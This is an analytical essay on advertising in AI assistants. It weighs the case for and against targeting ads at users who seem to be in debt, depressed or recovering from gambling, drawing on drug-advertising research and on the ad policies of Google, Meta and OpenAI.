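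The former gambler is the hardest case for an opt-in. Suppose they ask for casino bonuses one night. Collins Rice thought that RTM wanted the marketing he received, and perhaps craved it, so asking for an ad does not always mean choosing it freely. But the former gambler is an adult and may have good reasons for changing their mind about gambling. GAMSTOP, Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, deals with this by letting people bar themselves from betting sites for a fixed period, which they cannot cut short. The assistant's operator could treat an earlier decision to quit in the same way and accept no payment for showing this user gambling offers, even at their request. The user could still find a casino in seconds, so the rule would barely limit their freedom, and the operator would not profit if the request turned out to be a relapse.

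## The case for allowing it, and what drug advertising to consumers shows

In the Cato Institute's *Promoting Wellness or Waste*, the marketing professor Bradley Shapiro cites survey evidence that only about half of people who have had a depression-related disorder have received any professional treatment. If an assistant detects signs of depression in someone who asks only about sleep, showing them an ad for a treatment that works may leave them better off than showing them nothing, even though the operator and the advertiser profit. A ban on the commercial use of inferred vulnerabilities would prevent some of this good along with the harm.

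People who would allow the practice can make four main arguments. Relevant offers can meet real needs. Keeping offers from people because they are ill or poor can itself harm them. Advertising pays for free access. And search engines and human salespeople already respond to the same needs.

### Offers that meet a need

A tenant who has never heard of credit unions cannot ask an assistant to find one. In 1961 the economist George Stigler called advertising "an immensely powerful instrument for the elimination of ignorance", because it saves buyers the work of finding out who sells what. People in trouble may have the most to gain from advertising, because their needs are more urgent and someone who is depressed or exhausted may not search at all.

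But the ad space goes to the advertiser with the best combination of bid and expected clicks, and the best offer for the tenant may earn its seller very little. Suppose the tenant needs £300 for a month, and the loan costs any lender £15 to provide. A credit union that charges £20 makes £5, while a lender that charges £50 makes £35 and can pay seven times as much for the customer. The credit union would win the auction only if tenants were far more likely to click on its ad, and a frightened person may not compare the two. A free debt adviser makes nothing from the tenant and may not bid at all.

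The economist Phillip Nelson argued more optimistically in 1974 that sellers of good products can afford to advertise more, because satisfied customers come back and so make a first sale worth more. This probably holds for coffee. The argument is weaker for mattresses, which people buy once in ten years, and the effect can reverse for casinos and payday lenders, whose most frequent customers may be the ones in most trouble.

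An assistant can also mention the credit union in its own answer, without payment. The ad then helps only if the answer would have missed a good option, such as a new or local service. Nobody has published data on how often that happens.

### Keeping offers from people who need them

In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down a Virginia rule that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. The court reasoned that hiding prices did the most harm to "the poor, the sick, and particularly the aged", who spent much of their income on medicines and were least able to shop around. In *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026), the law professor Todd Zywicki uses the ruling to argue against new limits on drug advertising, which he says deprive patients of information they could discuss with their doctors.

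Even expensive credit sometimes helps. For a study published in 2010, the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman had a South African lender reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. The loans cost about 200% a year, yet the people who were offered them did better on a wide range of measures than those who were not. But in 2011 Brian Melzer found that Americans with easier access to payday loans had more difficulty paying their rent, mortgages and utility bills. Because the evidence is mixed, an operator that hid all loan offers from users who seemed poor would probably hurt some of them.

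But a rule against acting on inferred vulnerabilities would not have this effect by itself. The tenant could still see loans by asking for them, and lenders could still advertise to users in general. Missing a targeted ad is also much less serious than being refused a loan.

A protective filter withholds offers from some people, many of whom it will have flagged by mistake. An operator can limit the damage by withholding only ads for products that are especially dangerous to the person, such as casino ads for someone who has quit gambling. The operator has no good reason to hide job vacancies or cheap broadband from someone who seems depressed. It could also tell users that the filter exists and let them turn it off.

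Permission also doesn't guarantee that people receive good offers. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported in 2019 that fewer women than men saw an ad for careers in science and technology, although the advertiser had meant it for both. Other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women, so the system showed the ad more often to men, who were cheaper to reach. A system that can infer poverty could likewise show the best mortgage deals to richer users and show the tenant payday loans instead. People worried about exclusion therefore have reasons both to allow these inferences and to restrict them.

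### Paying for free access

Many people cannot afford a monthly subscription, and the poorest of them may have no other source of patient, private advice. If ads pay for a free assistant, a restriction that reduces ad revenue could take that advice away from the people it was meant to protect.

At the rate reported for August 2026, ads bring in less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI's revenue goal for 2030 would come to about $83 for each of those users, an amount that matters to a tenant who is £300 short.

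However, the argument supports advertising in general, and an operator can carry ads without choosing them based on users' distress. Suppose targeting distress added 5% to ad revenue. Giving it up would cost about 4 cents per user a year now, and about $4 if OpenAI met its goal. The operator could make up the loss with a few more ordinary ads or slightly tighter limits on free messages.

British bookmakers make most of their profits from a few customers who have a gambling problem or are at risk of one. If loan and casino ads in assistants followed the same pattern, people in difficulty would be paying for everybody else's free use. The share of revenue that depends on distress is unknown outside the companies, but it could be well above 5%, because lenders have long paid some of the highest prices per click in search advertising. A larger share would make a ban more costly, but it would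 also mean that the free service relied more heavily on people in trouble, which is not a reason to allow the practice.

### Search engines and salespeople

Someone who types "can't pay rent" into a search engine may well see ads for loans. A car dealer notices when a buyer is desperate, and an undertaker sells almost entirely to the bereaved. If society allows all this, a rule for assistants alone looks arbitrary. It might also be futile, since a tenant could still open a search engine and see an ad from the same lender.

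Society often allows sales to people in difficulty only under special rules. Since 1984 American undertakers have had to give customers itemised prices, because grieving people find it hard to shop around. Many countries let people cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman within a few days. In 2017 Google stopped selling ads on many searches for addiction treatment after reporters described how dishonest clinics and brokers used the ads to find patients. These examples support allowing such sales, but with safeguards.

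The comparison with search is reasonable for a labelled ad outside the answer. In the experiment with free ebooks, an assistant that merely listed sponsored books first was little better at promoting them than a search page, and only active persuasion made a large difference. So an operator can't justify a sponsored recommendation by pointing to search results.

An assistant also learns more about a user than a search engine does from a three-word query, and unlike a car dealer, it may have spent the previous half hour giving that user confidential advice. It deals with far more people than any salesman, too. A pushy dealer may mislead a few hundred buyers in a career, but a slight bias toward expensive loans in one ad system could affect millions of people, none of whom would see how it treated the others.

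### The American rules on drug advertising

Whether people with a problem benefit from offers aimed at them is partly an empirical question, and prescription drug advertising provides some of the best evidence. The customers are ill by definition, but they are better protected than in most markets because a regulator has approved the product, the ad must disclose risks, and a doctor must prescribe the drug.

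Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, names only the United States and New Zealand as countries where companies may legally advertise branded prescription drugs on television. Drug companies would like more countries to allow it. Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi (2023), in *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban*, describe pressure on other governments to permit such ads, often on the grounds that they teach people about diseases and treatments.

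The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires "fair balance" in ads that name a drug and its use, meaning that they must present the drug's risks as well as its benefits. A print ad must include a "brief summary", which can run to pages and generally covers every risk in the drug's approved labelling. A television or radio ad must include a "major statement", a spoken account of the drug's most important side effects and of who should not take it.

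Broadcasters' ads must also carry the brief summary unless the company makes "adequate provision" for people to get the full labelling elsewhere. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) explains that this alternative dates from 1969 but companies hardly used it until the FDA issued draft guidance in 1997, which it finalised in 1999. Under the guidance, companies could refer viewers to a website, a free telephone number, a print ad and their doctor. This made 30-second ads practical, and the first television commercials for an antidepressant, Paxil, appeared in 1999.

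A company can comply with a duty to disclose risks and still make them hard to take in, for example by having the narrator read them quickly over pictures of a family picnic. FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) therefore sets five standards for the major statement, with which companies had to comply from 20 November 2024:

1. The language must be easy for consumers to understand.
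2. The audio must be at least as understandable as the rest of the ad.
3. On television, the same information must appear as text while the narrator reads it, for long enough to read.
4. The size and style of the text must make it easy to read.
5. Sounds and images must not interfere with understanding the risks.

The FDA's economic reason for these rules is that sellers profit from presenting a drug's benefits well but not from explaining its dangers clearly. It also cites research in which some consumers wrongly believed that companies cannot advertise drugs with serious side effects. Regulation can make people trust an ad more than they should, and users of an assistant might similarly assume that it has vetted every product in the box below its answer.

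Drug companies must send their ads to the FDA when they first run them, but the agency usually cannot require them earlier. Companies submitted 564 new television ads in 2020. Doctors are a further safeguard, because patients need a prescription to buy the drug. But patients still decide whether to see a doctor, which drug to ask about, and whether to keep taking it, and ads can affect all these decisions.

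### The crackdown since September 2025

On 9 September 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the government to enforce these rules more strictly and require the ads to include more information about risks. *Memorandum on Addressing Misleading Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (Trump, 2025) states that the ads can mislead people, encourage medication over lifestyle changes, interfere in the relationship between doctor and patient, and favour expensive drugs over cheaper generics.

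The FDA announced the same day that it was sending thousands of letters to drug companies, including more than 100 that told them to stop or correct particular promotions. It also planned to watch social media more closely. Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025) lists chatbot interactions among the agency's targets.

The letters have mostly concerned online material. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, reports a count by the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for television companies. By 30 September 2026, the FDA had sent 296 letters about promotional material. Of these, 212 were formal warning letters, including 201 about websites for branded drugs. Only 52 of the 296 letters named television ads. The bureau has an interest in making television ads appear compliant, but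 drug companies do now spend far more online than on television. In 2025 they spent $18.7 billion online and $6.9 billion on television.

The FDA also wants to abolish the adequate-provision alternative, which would require broadcast ads to include the full brief summary. Latham & Watkins reported in July 2026 that the agency planned to publish its proposal in December and then take public comments. Experts quoted in *Experts*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, said the change could amount to a ban because ads would become too long and costly, and that viewers would find such ads hard to understand. Zywicki quotes the FDA as expecting "a decrease or cessation of product advertising".

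The campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA in July for an outright ban, arguing that better rules and enforcement can't adequately reduce the harm. That proposal is at least straightforward, whereas reading out several pages of risks is a poor way to help people understand them and works against the 2023 rule's emphasis on clarity.

### Actors who asked for antidepressants

The most informative experiment tested what happens when a patient follows the advice to "ask your doctor". Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) trained actors to play patients for *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, and sent them on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in three American cities. The doctors had agreed to take part, but they suspected that a patient was an actor in only 13% of visits.

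Half of the roles were patients with symptoms of major depression. The others had adjustment disorder with depressed mood, a milder reaction to a stressful event that often passes without medication. The researchers randomly assigned each actor to ask for a particular brand, to ask for medicine in general, or to make no request. The table gives the share of visits in which the doctor prescribed an antidepressant.

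| Symptoms | Asked for a brand | Asked for medicine in general | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 53% | 76% | 31% |
| Adjustment disorder | 55% | 39% | 10% |

The study's results support both sides of the argument about drug ads. Among the actors portraying major depression who asked for nothing, 44% did not receive even minimally acceptable care. In the study, that meant an antidepressant, a referral to a mental-health specialist or another appointment within two weeks. The share without such care fell to 2% among those who made a general request for medication and 10% among those who requested a brand, so asking for a drug evidently helped people who needed treatment.

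But doctors also prescribed medicine for adjustment disorder more than five times as often when actors requested a brand, and most of those prescriptions were probably needless. NIMH's *Actor-Patients’ Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* reports that doctors also recorded a possible mental-health diagnosis for 50% of the actors portraying adjustment disorder who requested medicine, compared with 18% of those who did not.

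The kind of request made a large difference. Asking for a brand raised prescribing by 22 percentage points for major depression and 45 points for adjustment disorder, while asking for medicine in general raised it by 45 points for major depression and 29 points for adjustment disorder. Yet a company that pays for an ad usually wants people to ask for its brand.

The balance of good and harm also depends on who asks. Suppose an assistant shows antidepressant ads to people it flags as depressed, and 1,000 of them go to a doctor. Of these, 300 have major depression, roughly the share of correct flags in the earlier imaginary example, and the other 700 have an adjustment disorder. If they all ask for the advertised brand, the trial's results imply about 66 extra prescriptions for major depression and 315 for adjustment disorder. If they all ask for medication in general terms, the numbers are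 about 135 and 203.

These figures are only illustrative. The trial took place more than 20 years ago and measured the effect of requests, not ads. Real patients may also ask less confidently than actors or ignore the prescription they receive. Still, the trial shows that doctors often prescribe what patients ask for, despite having years of training and no obvious stake in the sale.

### What happened where more ads ran

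Researchers can't measure the effect of drug ads just by comparing sales in places with many ads and places with few, because drug companies may advertise more where more people are depressed, and sales would be higher there anyway.

Shapiro dealt with this by using the borders between American television markets. Each county belongs to one market and receives that market's local ads. Neighbouring counties on either side of a border tend to have similar weather, jobs and people but may see different numbers of ads. Shapiro compared antidepressant prescriptions along 153 such borders from 1997 to 2003. After allowing for lasting differences between the two sides and for changes that affected both, he tested whether prescriptions rose faster on the side where advertising had risen more. Ads for over-the-counter sleep aids had no meaningful effect on antidepressant prescriptions, as expected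 if the method works.

A company's ads increased its rivals' sales as well as its own. At low levels of advertising, a rival's ads raised a brand's sales about two-thirds as much as the brand's own ads did. This may be because viewers remember the description of depression but forget the name of the pill, or because their doctor chooses a different one. The ads did more to bring people into treatment than to move them from one brand to another.

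Assuming more treatment is good, the companies therefore have too little incentive to advertise. Shapiro estimated that a joint body acting for the whole industry would advertise four times as much as competing companies and increase antidepressant sales by 18%, but treated these numbers as upper limits. Such a body would have no reason to promote one brand over another.

Some of the extra prescriptions could still be unnecessary. Shapiro (2022), in *Promoting Wellness or Waste*, applied the same border method to insurance claims and employers' attendance records to test whether the extra patients benefited. A 10% increase in antidepressant advertising raised new prescriptions by 0.3%, at a cost of about $32 million, and reduced absence from work by an amount worth about $770 million. The study found no effect on drug prices, generic use, reported side effects or visits to therapists.

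Those benefits are 24 times the costs, which looks too high. If a year of treatment costs $500, $32 million pays for 64,000 patients, and each would have to gain about $12,000 in wages. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, that is almost three months' pay. Treatment can make that much difference for a person who would otherwise be on long-term sick leave, but it seems high for an average. Shapiro acknowledges in the Cato Institute summary that the data had limited power to detect an effect on work, because many other things influence attendance. The study is better evidence that the effect was positive than that it was this large.

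Attendance is also only one measure of health. The Becker Friedman Institute, the University of Chicago centre that published the working paper, notes that the figures may miss headaches and other mild side effects that patients don't report, and that they also miss some benefits, such as feeling better. It warns that ads for other kinds of drugs may have different results. Depression is unusually well suited to advertising because many people who have it are untreated and may not recognise it.

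The large effects in the experiment with actors are compatible with the small effect of television ads, because a patient's request strongly influences the doctor but most people who see an ad never ask for the drug. An assistant that aimed ads at the people most likely to ask would have a larger effect per ad, whether that helped or harmed them.

Alpert, Lakdawalla and Sood (2023) found signs of a benefit with a different method. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover prescription drugs in 2006, drug companies increased their advertising most in areas with many older residents. Younger people in those areas saw the extra ads but did not get the new insurance, so the researchers could attribute changes in their use of medicines to the ads. More of these younger people started treatment, and those already on a drug took it more reliably. They also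 used more generic drugs, which the companies had not advertised.

Ads can bring people to a useful treatment and mislead them at the same time. *Disease Mongering in Drug Promotion* (2006) examined 21 letters in which the FDA had objected to consumer advertising. In 15 of them, the agency raised concerns such as exaggerating a disease or promoting a drug for conditions outside its approved use. The article also describes a review by Lacasse and Leo, who found a lack of evidence that a serotonin deficiency causes depression. They questioned why the FDA had paid so little attention to antidepressant ads that blamed a chemical imbalance. That explanation has spread well beyond advertising, and Shapiro's summary for the Cato Institute repeats it.

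This evidence supports the claim that relevant offers can meet real needs, at least for one undertreated illness under strict rules. It gives less support to using inferred vulnerabilities, because the television ads in these studies reached everyone in an area, depressed or not. It also suggests that the benefit can be had without advertising a brand. The Becker Friedman Institute proposes public announcements about depression that name no brand, and an assistant can do something similar without an advertiser. It can tell the person who sleeps badly that weeks of poor sleep and low mood are sometimes signs of depression, and that a doctor could help. If they then ask the doctor about treatment in general, they will be making the kind of request that worked best in the experiment with actors.

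### Safeguards that would work in a chat

An assistant's operator could copy some of the drug rules almost unchanged. It could accept ads only for products or sellers that a competent body has checked, such as approved medicines or licensed lenders. It could also require the ad box to include the equivalent of a major statement in plain words. For a loan, this might be the total cost in pounds of repaying over three months, shown as prominently as the promise of fast money. Seeing similar totals led payday borrowers to borrow less, so the disclosure would probably help.

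Ads in a chat are harder to review than television commercials. A commercial has a fixed script, and regulators, journalists and rival companies can all watch it. A labelled ad in a chat may also have fixed wording, but the wording doesn't show who sees the ad or when. An FDA official could approve every word of a sleep-medicine ad without learning that the system shows it mainly to people who write as if they were in despair.

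A sponsored conversation has no script. A business can write instructions for its "Sponsored Agent" on OpenAI's platform, but the agent composes each reply for one user, and normally nobody else sees it. The FDA received 564 new television ads in a year, while a popular agent could produce that many different sales pitches in minutes.

Testers could instead use the method Kravitz and colleagues used on doctors, whose consultations are also private. They could send invented users to the assistant without warning, vary one detail, such as the signs of distress, and compare the ads and replies. Software could run thousands of these visits a day at little cost. The operator must not be able to recognise the testers, and testing a system that relies on months of stored conversations would require invented users with equally long histories. Regulators might also need access to records of which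 ads real users saw.

The doctor is the hardest safeguard to replace. No independent professional has to approve a sale by a casino, a mattress shop or an expensive lender. A lender may check whether the tenant can repay, but it profits from making the loan. The protection is weakening even for medicines, because some online clinics both employ the prescriber and sell the drug. This already matters for assistants because ChatGPT now accepts some health ads.

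Visiting a doctor also takes time. Someone who sees a commercial on Monday night may not get an appointment until the following week, and a passing mood may have lifted by then. A tenant who clicks on a loan ad can have the money within the hour. An operator could recreate part of that delay by not showing loan ads in the conversation where the tenant first mentions the arrears. The tenant could still ask to see loans immediately, but lenders couldn't advertise to them when they are most frightened.

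The assistant could act as a gatekeeper. It often has more information about the user's circumstances than a doctor gets in a short appointment, and it could warn the tenant that the loan in the box costs more than the late fee. But the operator earns money when the tenant clicks. The doctors in the experiment had no such interest, and they still prescribed an antidepressant to more than half of the actors who asked for a brand they probably did not need.

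## Company bans on sensitive targeting

Companies that sell online advertising have their own rules against targeting people in difficulty. These rules can restrict who may advertise, where ads may appear, or what data may be used to choose them. An advertiser rule might bar payday lenders. A placement rule might bar all ads from a chat where a tenant says they are behind on rent. A data rule might allow ads in all of the tenant's chats, as long as the unpaid rent plays no part in choosing them.

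None of these is enough alone. A company with only a placement rule can keep ads out of a chat about rent but still use that chat to choose an ad for a later one about recipes. A company with only a data rule might show a loan ad below the rent chat by chance. If a company only checks its advertisers, the lenders that pass can target the most frightened tenants.

### Google and Meta before chatbots

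Google's policy on personalised advertising forbids advertisers to target people based on personal hardship, because the company does not want ads to exploit users' difficulties. The ban covers health conditions, money trouble, relationship problems, criminal records, and abuse or trauma. A bankruptcy lawyer, for example, may not collect a list of people who visited the firm's website and use it to show them ads on other sites. The ban also applies to helpful services, such as homeless shelters.

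Google does not apply its ban on sensitive targeting to ads that respond to a search, so a bankruptcy lawyer can still bid on the words "file for bankruptcy". For loans, it also restricts what advertisers can offer. In 2016 it stopped accepting ads for personal loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans that cost 36% a year or more. This rule excludes a lender charging 400% whatever the user searches for, without anyone having to judge whether the user is desperate.

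On 19 January 2022, Meta stopped letting advertisers select people by their interest in causes, organisations or public figures connected with health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation. Advertisers could no longer pick people interested in "chemotherapy", for instance. Meta did not name money trouble as one of the subjects. Advertisers could still upload lists of their own customers and ask Meta to find similar people.

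A separate Meta rule bars ads from implying that the advertiser knows about the reader's health or finances, so a lender may not open an ad by asking whether the reader is broke. The rule spares people an unpleasant surprise, but it also makes targeting harder to notice. If two lenders target the same people because they are in debt, only the lender whose ad reveals that reason breaks the rule.

### What Meta excludes from its assistant's chats

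When Meta announced that chats with Meta AI would help select ads, it said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religious or philosophical views, political views, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, and trade union membership. The list closely resembles the categories of sensitive data in European law, which predates chatbots.

Meta's list of excluded topics does not include debt, or loneliness unless Meta counts it as a mental-health matter. Addiction would probably count as health when a user asks about treatment, but a user who chats about last night's poker game has only expressed an interest in gambling. Meta gave the list as examples, so it may exclude other topics, but it has not promised to.

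*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* notes that it remains unclear how Meta will moderate the excluded subjects. This is difficult because people mix subjects. A tenant might write that they have been too depressed to work and cannot pay the rent. Meta could discard the whole conversation, or it could ignore the depression and keep the information about rent, and either might fit its promise.

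### What OpenAI excludes

OpenAI's rules are much more detailed. The 20 November version of its *Ad policies* (2026) bars ads in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as letting it displace human support. It also bars them in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and in those that show significant mental distress. A last category, personal vulnerability, covers grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, housing instability, urgent legal jeopardy and serious financial hardship.

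Debt and loneliness are therefore covered, at least when they are serious. Addiction is not named, though it would often count as a health condition. OpenAI also keeps ads out of discussions of gambling and some requests about alcohol and smoking, but it lists these under brand safety. Someone who writes that they can't stop buying clothes online fits neither list well, and shops are among the main advertisers on ChatGPT.

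When deciding whether to show ads in a conversation, OpenAI considers its subject, whether that subject is central, and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily block ads. The tenant who asks how to get through the month should see no ads, because the arrears are disclosed and central to the conversation. The person who sleeps badly may still see them, because the system would have to infer the depression.

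The former gambler gets the least protection. Their request for weekend ideas contains nothing sensitive. OpenAI refuses gambling ads, including those for lotteries and online betting, but it may accept a casino resort's ad for a hotel stay, and this user could still see that ad.

The ad policies restrict where ads can appear, but they have no matching restriction on the data used to choose them. When personalisation is on, OpenAI can use past chats and saved memories to choose ads. Under these policies, a conversation about debt, in which no ad could appear, could still influence the ads in a later conversation about something else. OpenAI may prevent this in practice, but the policies do not commit it to doing so.

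### How OpenAI's rules changed

At the launch in February 2026, OpenAI promised that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". It published its ad policies the next month and had revised them seven times by the end of November.

| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | First published version |
| April | Ads near medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default |
| May | New section on how OpenAI reviews ads and deals with violations |
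| July | New rules for advertisers, and clearer lists of eligible health and finance products |
| August | Policy on housing and job listings clarified; ads for legal services allowed in the US |
| September | OpenAI's right to refuse ads that conflict with its business interests clarified |
| November | More detail on placement and advertisers |

The April change matters most for vulnerable users. Before April, a question about how payday loans work was off limits because of its subject, but since then it has been eligible unless the software detects that the user is in trouble. The old rule also protected people who were in trouble and did not say so, and an outsider could check it by asking a few questions about loans, whereas the new rule depends on what the software detects about each user.

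OpenAI had a reason to change its ban. A block on all financial advice also keeps a budgeting app away from someone with a good salary who wants to save more, which protects nobody. But OpenAI could have reopened such subjects one at a time and left loans until last.

OpenAI did not revise all its public statements to reflect the change. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that the February announcement still contained the original promise in August, although OpenAI had updated the post three times. On its help page, OpenAI now promises only that ads will not appear near "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics".

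### Loans but no debt advice

OpenAI may approve American advertisers of personal loans, credit cards and mortgages, case by case. It refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair and debt assistance. It also refuses ads from government bodies, including public service announcements and information about government services.

Both refusals have respectable reasons, since some debt-settlement firms charge people in trouble for very little help, and government messages can be political. But together they mean that a lender can apply to advertise while a charity that gives free debt advice, or a city with a fund for tenants behind on rent, cannot. Unlike Google's rules, OpenAI's published rules also set no ceiling on the price of a loan.

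In the tenant's chat this should do little harm, because no ad may appear there and ChatGPT can mention the charity in its answer. It matters more in a conversation that the filter misclassifies. If the tenant asks only how to budget for next month, the ad below the answer could be for a loan but not for free debt advice.

The placement rules also block some useful ads. In the United States, OpenAI may accept disease-awareness campaigns, which are the closest thing to the unbranded announcements about depression that the research on drug advertising seems to support. But it keeps ads out of conversations about a user's own mental health, so these campaigns can't appear in the chats of people who say they are depressed. This loss is probably acceptable, because the assistant can itself suggest seeing a doctor.

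### Proxies

Advertisers barred from targeting people by a sensitive trait can look for a proxy, an innocuous signal that closely tracks the trait. Journalists at The Markup reported in 2022 that advertisers on Facebook could still find obvious substitutes for many of the interests Meta had removed.

Conversations contain many proxies for sensitive traits. Suppose OpenAI approves a lender and keeps its ads out of every chat that shows serious hardship. The lender can still write context hints that describe people selling furniture quickly, looking for extra shifts or cooking for a family on very little. None of these subjects is sensitive, but people short of money will raise them more often than others. A reviewer could reject hints plainly about poverty, but it would be absurd to ban ads from every chat about cheap recipes.

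Software can find proxies for sensitive traits without an advertiser's help. After a legal settlement in 2019, Facebook offered housing, job and credit advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers without using age, sex or postcode. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found that its audiences were skewed by sex and age almost as much as those of the ordinary tool, because the remaining data carried much of the same information. A rule that only deletes a field marked "depressed" or "in debt" would probably fail in the same way, so a company has to check who sees the ads.

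### Delivery that skews by itself

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, describe three reasons why an advertiser who wants to reach everyone equally may fail to do so. The ad system predicts which people will find an ad relevant, and its predictions may follow stereotypes. Some people are more expensive to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them. Groups also differ in how often they click on ads.

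In one experiment that Corpus and Koenecke review, more than 80% of the people to whom Facebook delivered bodybuilding ads were men. In another, ads for predatory colleges went to Black users more often than to white users. Corpus and Koenecke's own case involved a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but over several months in 2024 its ads went disproportionately to users Google had labelled as male. It reduced the skew by setting separate ad budgets for men, women and people of unknown gender.

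Competition among advertisers could concentrate loan ads on people in financial trouble, even if those people clicked on them no more often than anyone else. If banks and travel firms outbid lenders for richer users, the lenders will win the ad auctions for poorer ones.

After the US government brought a discrimination case against it, Meta adopted a partial remedy for housing, job and credit ads. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts delivery until the people who see an ad resemble the eligible audience in age, gender and race. Meta could not easily extend this to hardship, because it would first have to estimate which users were depressed or in debt. Equal delivery would also be the wrong aim for ads for expensive loans, which people in distress should see less often than others.

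An assistant's ad system adds another possible source of skew, because a language model interprets what the user wants. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's model does this over several turns of a conversation. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested two other models that judge how well an ad fits a search query. For instance, the researchers paired the same engineering recruitment ad with "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male". The correct judgement is the same for both, but in some comparisons the models' judgements shifted toward common stereotypes, especially about gender and occupation. The researchers did not test signs of hardship. If a model also associates poverty with payday loans, it might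 rate a loan ad as more relevant to a user who sounds poor, even when the user asks about something else.

### Customer lists and ads from outside

An advertiser may already know who is in trouble and tell the platform whom to reach. *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026), a newsletter from the news site 404 Media, reported in October 2026 that advertisers can target ChatGPT users by phone number or email address. Cox calls this normal in the advertising business but doubts that most users know about it.

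According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's report, OpenAI compares an advertiser's uploaded list with its own users and lets the advertiser target the matches. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company usually deletes the files within 24 hours, advertisers cannot see who matched, and being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users before it can target the people on a list or change its bids for them. It can use smaller lists only to exclude people.

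The 25,000-user minimum stops someone from singling out a former partner or the members of a small support group, but it would not stop a national lender from targeting several hundred thousand past borrowers. OpenAI also learns very little about what the people on a list have in common. PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users* reports that a file can hold up to five million identifiers, all of one type, such as email addresses. A list of people who defaulted on a loan would therefore look the same to OpenAI as a list of people who bought hiking boots.

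An advertiser can buy the names instead of collecting them itself. In 2023 Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, asked 37 American data brokers about buying information on people's mental health, and 11 were willing to sell it. A platform can require advertisers to confirm that they obtained their lists properly, but it can't tell from the identifiers whether they did.

OpenAI's placement rules would still keep a lender's ad out of a chat about hardship, but the ad could appear when the same person asks about holidays. A promise not to share chats with advertisers would not prevent this, because the knowledge of the vulnerability comes from the advertiser. OpenAI could close this gap by refusing uploaded lists from lenders and health advertisers, except lists of people to exclude. Exclusion lists can protect people, for example when a lender leaves out customers who have asked it to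 stop advertising to them.

Some ads come from outside the operator's ad business. Assistants can call other companies' tools, such as a shop's search function, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 public servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). It also tested some of the tools and found that many ads changed when a request on the same subject showed an intention to buy. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads collected had an explicit sponsored label.

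Ads placed in the results of an assistant's tools are still rare, but a filter on the ad box below the answer would not catch them, because the assistant's operator does not sell them and they arrive as ordinary text. A tenant who asks an assistant to search for ways to raise £300 could get a paid link inside the answer.

### Detecting distress in order to withhold an ad

A placement rule about hardship works only as well as the software that recognises hardship. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a model could reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. The error rates of depression detectors show that it can't do so perfectly, so the operator has to decide which errors to accept.

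*AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an attempt to train software to make a related decision, which is whether an ad would help with the user's current goal without harming the conversation. People labelled 30,000 conversations using written guidelines, and the developers used 27,000 of them. The developers found that words associated with products could trigger an ad even when the user's goal was not commercial. For example, a user who writes that no concealer can hide how much they have been crying might get an ad for make-up. The developers found it hard to remove this bias with instructions or ordinary fine-tuning.

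The developers tuned the software to avoid showing unwanted ads, even at the risk of missing some good opportunities. A hardship filter should have the same priority, but the operator will see the revenue lost to false alarms in its accounts, while an ad mistakenly shown to a distressed user brings in revenue and may never be noticed. An operator could resist the pressure to loosen the filter by publishing its error rates and having someone outside the advertising team set its threshold.

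An operator could also use a filter's inferences to sell, so it should make the judgement afresh in each conversation, use it only to withhold ads, and then delete it. This would not help the former gambler, who needs the system to remember between conversations. A setting that lets users block gambling, alcohol or loan ads themselves would suit them better, and it requires no inference. Meta announced a similar control for gambling and weight-loss ads when it removed its sensitive targeting options.

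### What audits have found

Outsiders can test how a company enforces its advertiser rules by trying to break them. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) describes a study in which volunteers posted 477 computer-generated ads on Google and Facebook around the 2018 US elections. It found systematic errors in how the companies enforced their political advertising rules. The same method would show whether OpenAI approves a lender that charges 400% interest, although OpenAI checks financial advertisers more closely than others.

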